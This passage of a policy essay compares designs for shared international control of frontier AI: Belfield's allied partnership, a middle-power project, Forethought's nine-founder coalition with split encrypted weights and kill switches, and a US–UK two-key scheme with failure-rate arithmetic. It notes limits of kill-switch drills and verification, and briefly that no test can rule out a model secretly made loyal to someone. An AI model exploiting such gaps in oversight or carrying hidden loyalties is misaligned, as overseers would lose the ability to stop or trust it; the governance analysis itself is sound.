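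Like a nuclear force, an AI system can also be made to survive an attack, but this doesn't require a second government. If a fire or a bomb destroys one data centre, the operator can run a copy of the weights elsewhere, as long as enough spare chips are available. One American company could arrange this with two sites. A second controller adds protection mainly against failures of command, such as a coup in Washington or a mistaken order that shuts down every American site.

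The argument from regional targeting is weak when applied to AI, because a server in Virginia can help to defend a power grid in Estonia. Computing power is scarce, so in a crisis that hit Europe and Asia at once, European data centres would leave more American chips free for Asian allies, much as European warheads might free American ones. But those data centres could run an American model, so Europe would not need its own model for this purpose.

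The argument that independent nuclear forces complicate an enemy's calculations mostly doesn't apply to AI, because most uses of AI threaten nobody. Computer security offers a narrow equivalent, since an attacker who has learned to evade one defensive model may fail against a different one. If governments used AI for sabotage, though, more independent controllers could make an enemy more afraid of a surprise attack.

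Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a joint project to make a surprise attack harder, because a leader planning one would first have to win over allies and companies, which would be hard to do secretly. A second nuclear centre, by contrast, adds a government that can act alone.

### Four designs for shared control

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train the largest models together. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear plants, would monitor each country's AI rules. Countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. Training would take place in the United States under American security. Allies could send requests to the central site, or licensed bodies in their own countries could host copies of the models. The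 agency would watch these bodies for copying and dangerous modifications, much as nuclear inspectors watch power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant.

Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions, because any voting system could end in deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. It would consult its allies, who could leave if they disliked the result. He ranks this partnership above a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility.

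The right to leave is a limited check, because allies would lose leverage as the project progressed. Before the joint data centre existed, an ally could use the threat of leaving to influence Washington, because the project would need its money, researchers or chip-making equipment. Once Washington had the finished model, it would have much less to lose if the ally left. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

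Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers that excludes the United States. It would have a few core sites and could spread some training across data centres in several countries. Appointed managers would run it with some independence, overseen by the member states. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish the weights or combine these options. This choice would matter a great deal for safety because nobody can recall published weights. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology from others. This is reassuring for countries that fear being cut off, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to withhold.

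Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches much more exact rules, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. France is not among them. All members would ban frontier training outside the project.

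The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore settle ordinary matters alone and block any decision. Any four of its eight partners could also block a major decision, because six of the nine founders would have to agree and at most five would.

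The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures are meant to stop the US government from seizing the project once it succeeds.

The arrangement would also be temporary, and the founders would agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the first project to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government, and that its founders could design better permanent rules after more thought and with AGI's help. Voting shares would stay fixed until those rules were agreed, so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

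The precedent for shared control is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded under interim rules in 1964. The United States accepted permanent rules in the early 1970s, but a government with a majority of the votes and half the data centres of the world's most powerful AI project would have much less reason to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that the Intelsat model is clearly better than others.

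The most centralised design would put most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites under an international body. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls a civilian project with pooled infrastructure a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. In a stricter version, the body could cut off computing power, each member could help halt dangerous work, and no member could do comparable work elsewhere.

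The last column of this table describes what a departing member could physically do, whatever the treaty required.

| Design | Who holds the weights | Who decides | Who can stop the system | What a departing member could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | A central American site, perhaps also licensed bodies in allied countries | The American government, after consultation | The American government; an ally can switch off a copy on its soil | Keep running any copy it hosts, without new models |
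| The middle-power partnership of Abecassis and colleagues | The founders choose | Appointed managers under member states; no set voting rule | Depends on the founders' choice | Take back its computers and staff, and keep any licensed copy |
| Forethought's temporary coalition | Nine founders, in encrypted parts | Weighted votes, with two-thirds rules for major decisions | All nine founders have access to kill switches | Withhold its part of the weights and seize data centres on its soil |
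| Jointly run sites | An international body | Member states, by an agreed rule | The body, and in stricter versions the members | Seize a site on its soil, or leave with its experts |

In every design, a country that hosts a site could try to take control of it. Belfield's partnership leaves the United States free to do so, while Forethought's design is meant to make the seized computers useless.

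### Two keys to start and one to stop

A smaller arrangement shows the trade-offs more clearly. Suppose that Britain hosts an American frontier model in a data centre in England. Both governments must consent to its use, but either can stop it. It might work like this:

1. The American developer sends encrypted weights, and each government holds half of the key.
2. The chips decrypt the weights in protected memory only after both governments have approved the software, the users and the tools that the model can reach.
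3. This approval expires after 24 hours unless both governments renew it.
4. Either government can cancel its approval at any time, and Britain can also cut the power.
5. Both governments receive the same logs.

The expiry date matters because an order to stop might not arrive. If the link to Washington fails, the system stops within a day even if nobody does anything. But an enemy could also stop it by cutting the link.

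Requiring two keys, as with the Thor missiles, makes wrongful use much rarer but makes the system more likely to fail to start. Letting either government stop the system makes it less likely that a stop will fail. Suppose that each government independently has a 20% chance of failing to stop a malfunctioning system within an hour. If either can stop it, there is a 4% chance that it will still be running after an hour, because both would have to fail. If stopping it required both governments, that chance would be 36%.

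The drawback of letting each government stop the system alone is that needless stops become more likely. If each government has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping the system in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is almost 10% with two governments. If each of the nine founders in Forethought's plan could use a kill switch alone, the chance would be 37%.

This arrangement would make accidents shorter than they would be with a copy that Britain controlled alone, though they might begin almost as often. It would also add a new kind of accident, a sudden stop, which could do serious harm if hospitals or air defences relied on the model. Britain would therefore need another system ready to take over.

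Shared control would have a mixed effect on unauthorised use. A prime minister who wanted to give the model access to police files on the opposition would need American approval. But two governments could not approve each of the thousands of requests a ministry might send in a day, so an intelligence officer with a valid login could misuse the system until someone noticed it in the logs. American officials reading the logs would provide a second check, but they would also learn what British intelligence was working on. The weights would be harder to steal than a copy that Britain could decrypt alone, but easier to steal than if they had never left the United States.

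A pause would become easy because either of the two governments could order one alone. But restarting the system would require both to agree, so a quarrel about trade could keep it off for weeks. The arrangement would also not restrain a Chinese model or the American company's other data centres.

Britain would still be exposed to another suspension like the one in June 2026, because the US government could switch off the model at any time.

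### Would an escape clause help?

An AI version of the Nassau clause would let Britain run the model alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. Britain would need the American half of the key, and the United States would have to lose its right to stop the model, because otherwise it could shut the model down soon after Britain started it.

If Britain kept a full key to the model in a safe, only its promise would stop it from using the model without American consent, so Washington would have to treat the model as one it had given away. If Britain could get the key only with American help, the clause letting it act alone would be meaningless, as de Gaulle thought the right to withdraw from the Multilateral Force was. The Nassau clause avoided this problem because Britain could operate its submarines alone.

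A submarine can also return to NATO command after a crisis. But if Britain used an escape clause to copy the decrypted weights, Washington could never be sure of getting every copy back, so it would have more reason to refuse such a clause than Kennedy had.

A third key holder could reduce the problem. Suppose Canada also held a key and any two of the three holders could start the model. With the 5% error rates of the Thor example, the chance of failing to act would fall to about 0.7%, from 9.75% when two holders must both agree, while the chance of wrongful use would rise from 0.25% to about 0.7%. But Washington would lose its veto over starting the model and would also have to give up its separate right to stop it. Britain would gain little if Canada gave in to American pressure.

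A clause that applied only to an older model would be easier for both sides to accept. Washington would keep its veto over the newest system, and Britain would have full control of one from a year earlier, which it could use to keep public services running through an interruption. Washington would risk losing a model that open-weight developers might soon match anyway, if they stayed several months behind. If progress were very fast, the older model would be a poor defence against attackers with newer ones, and the clause would be worth much less to Britain.

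### What the partners could verify

Belfield's partners would need to know where advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them for a secret training run, and whether licensed bodies have copied or altered a model. He suggests a register of individually numbered chips, followed by random audits. Auditors could also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with undeclared training. Later chips might be designed so that a large training run could not start until several governments had approved it, though this would not by itself let each government stop a run in progress.

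Many of these chip features still need research. A register of new chips would also miss many chips that smugglers have already moved. Belfield assumes that the best models will continue to need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and accepts that better algorithms or training across many sites would weaken his plan. This problem is more serious for jointly run sites, which offer little protection if a member can train a comparable model in secret.

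A middle-power partnership would also face risks from its suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the foreign owner of a data centre could tamper with a model or cut off its computing power. Members could avoid this by owning their data centres, but they would still depend on American-designed chips. They cannot fully check these chips for hidden functions because each one has billions of components.

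Forethought proposes dividing its coalition's encrypted weights only "if technically feasible". The weights would be difficult to protect once the chips had decrypted them, because the chips would have to withstand tampering by the government that controls the building, which could take one apart in a laboratory. The founders could test the kill switches with regular drills, but a successful drill would prove only that the switches worked that day on the computers the founders knew about.

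The founders would also vote on a model's values, but they could not confirm that training had produced those values. No current test can rule out that the developer has made the model secretly loyal to someone.

A member's departure would be even harder to check, because inspectors cannot prove that a country has deleted every copy of a file. The remaining members would have to plan as if the departing country had kept one.
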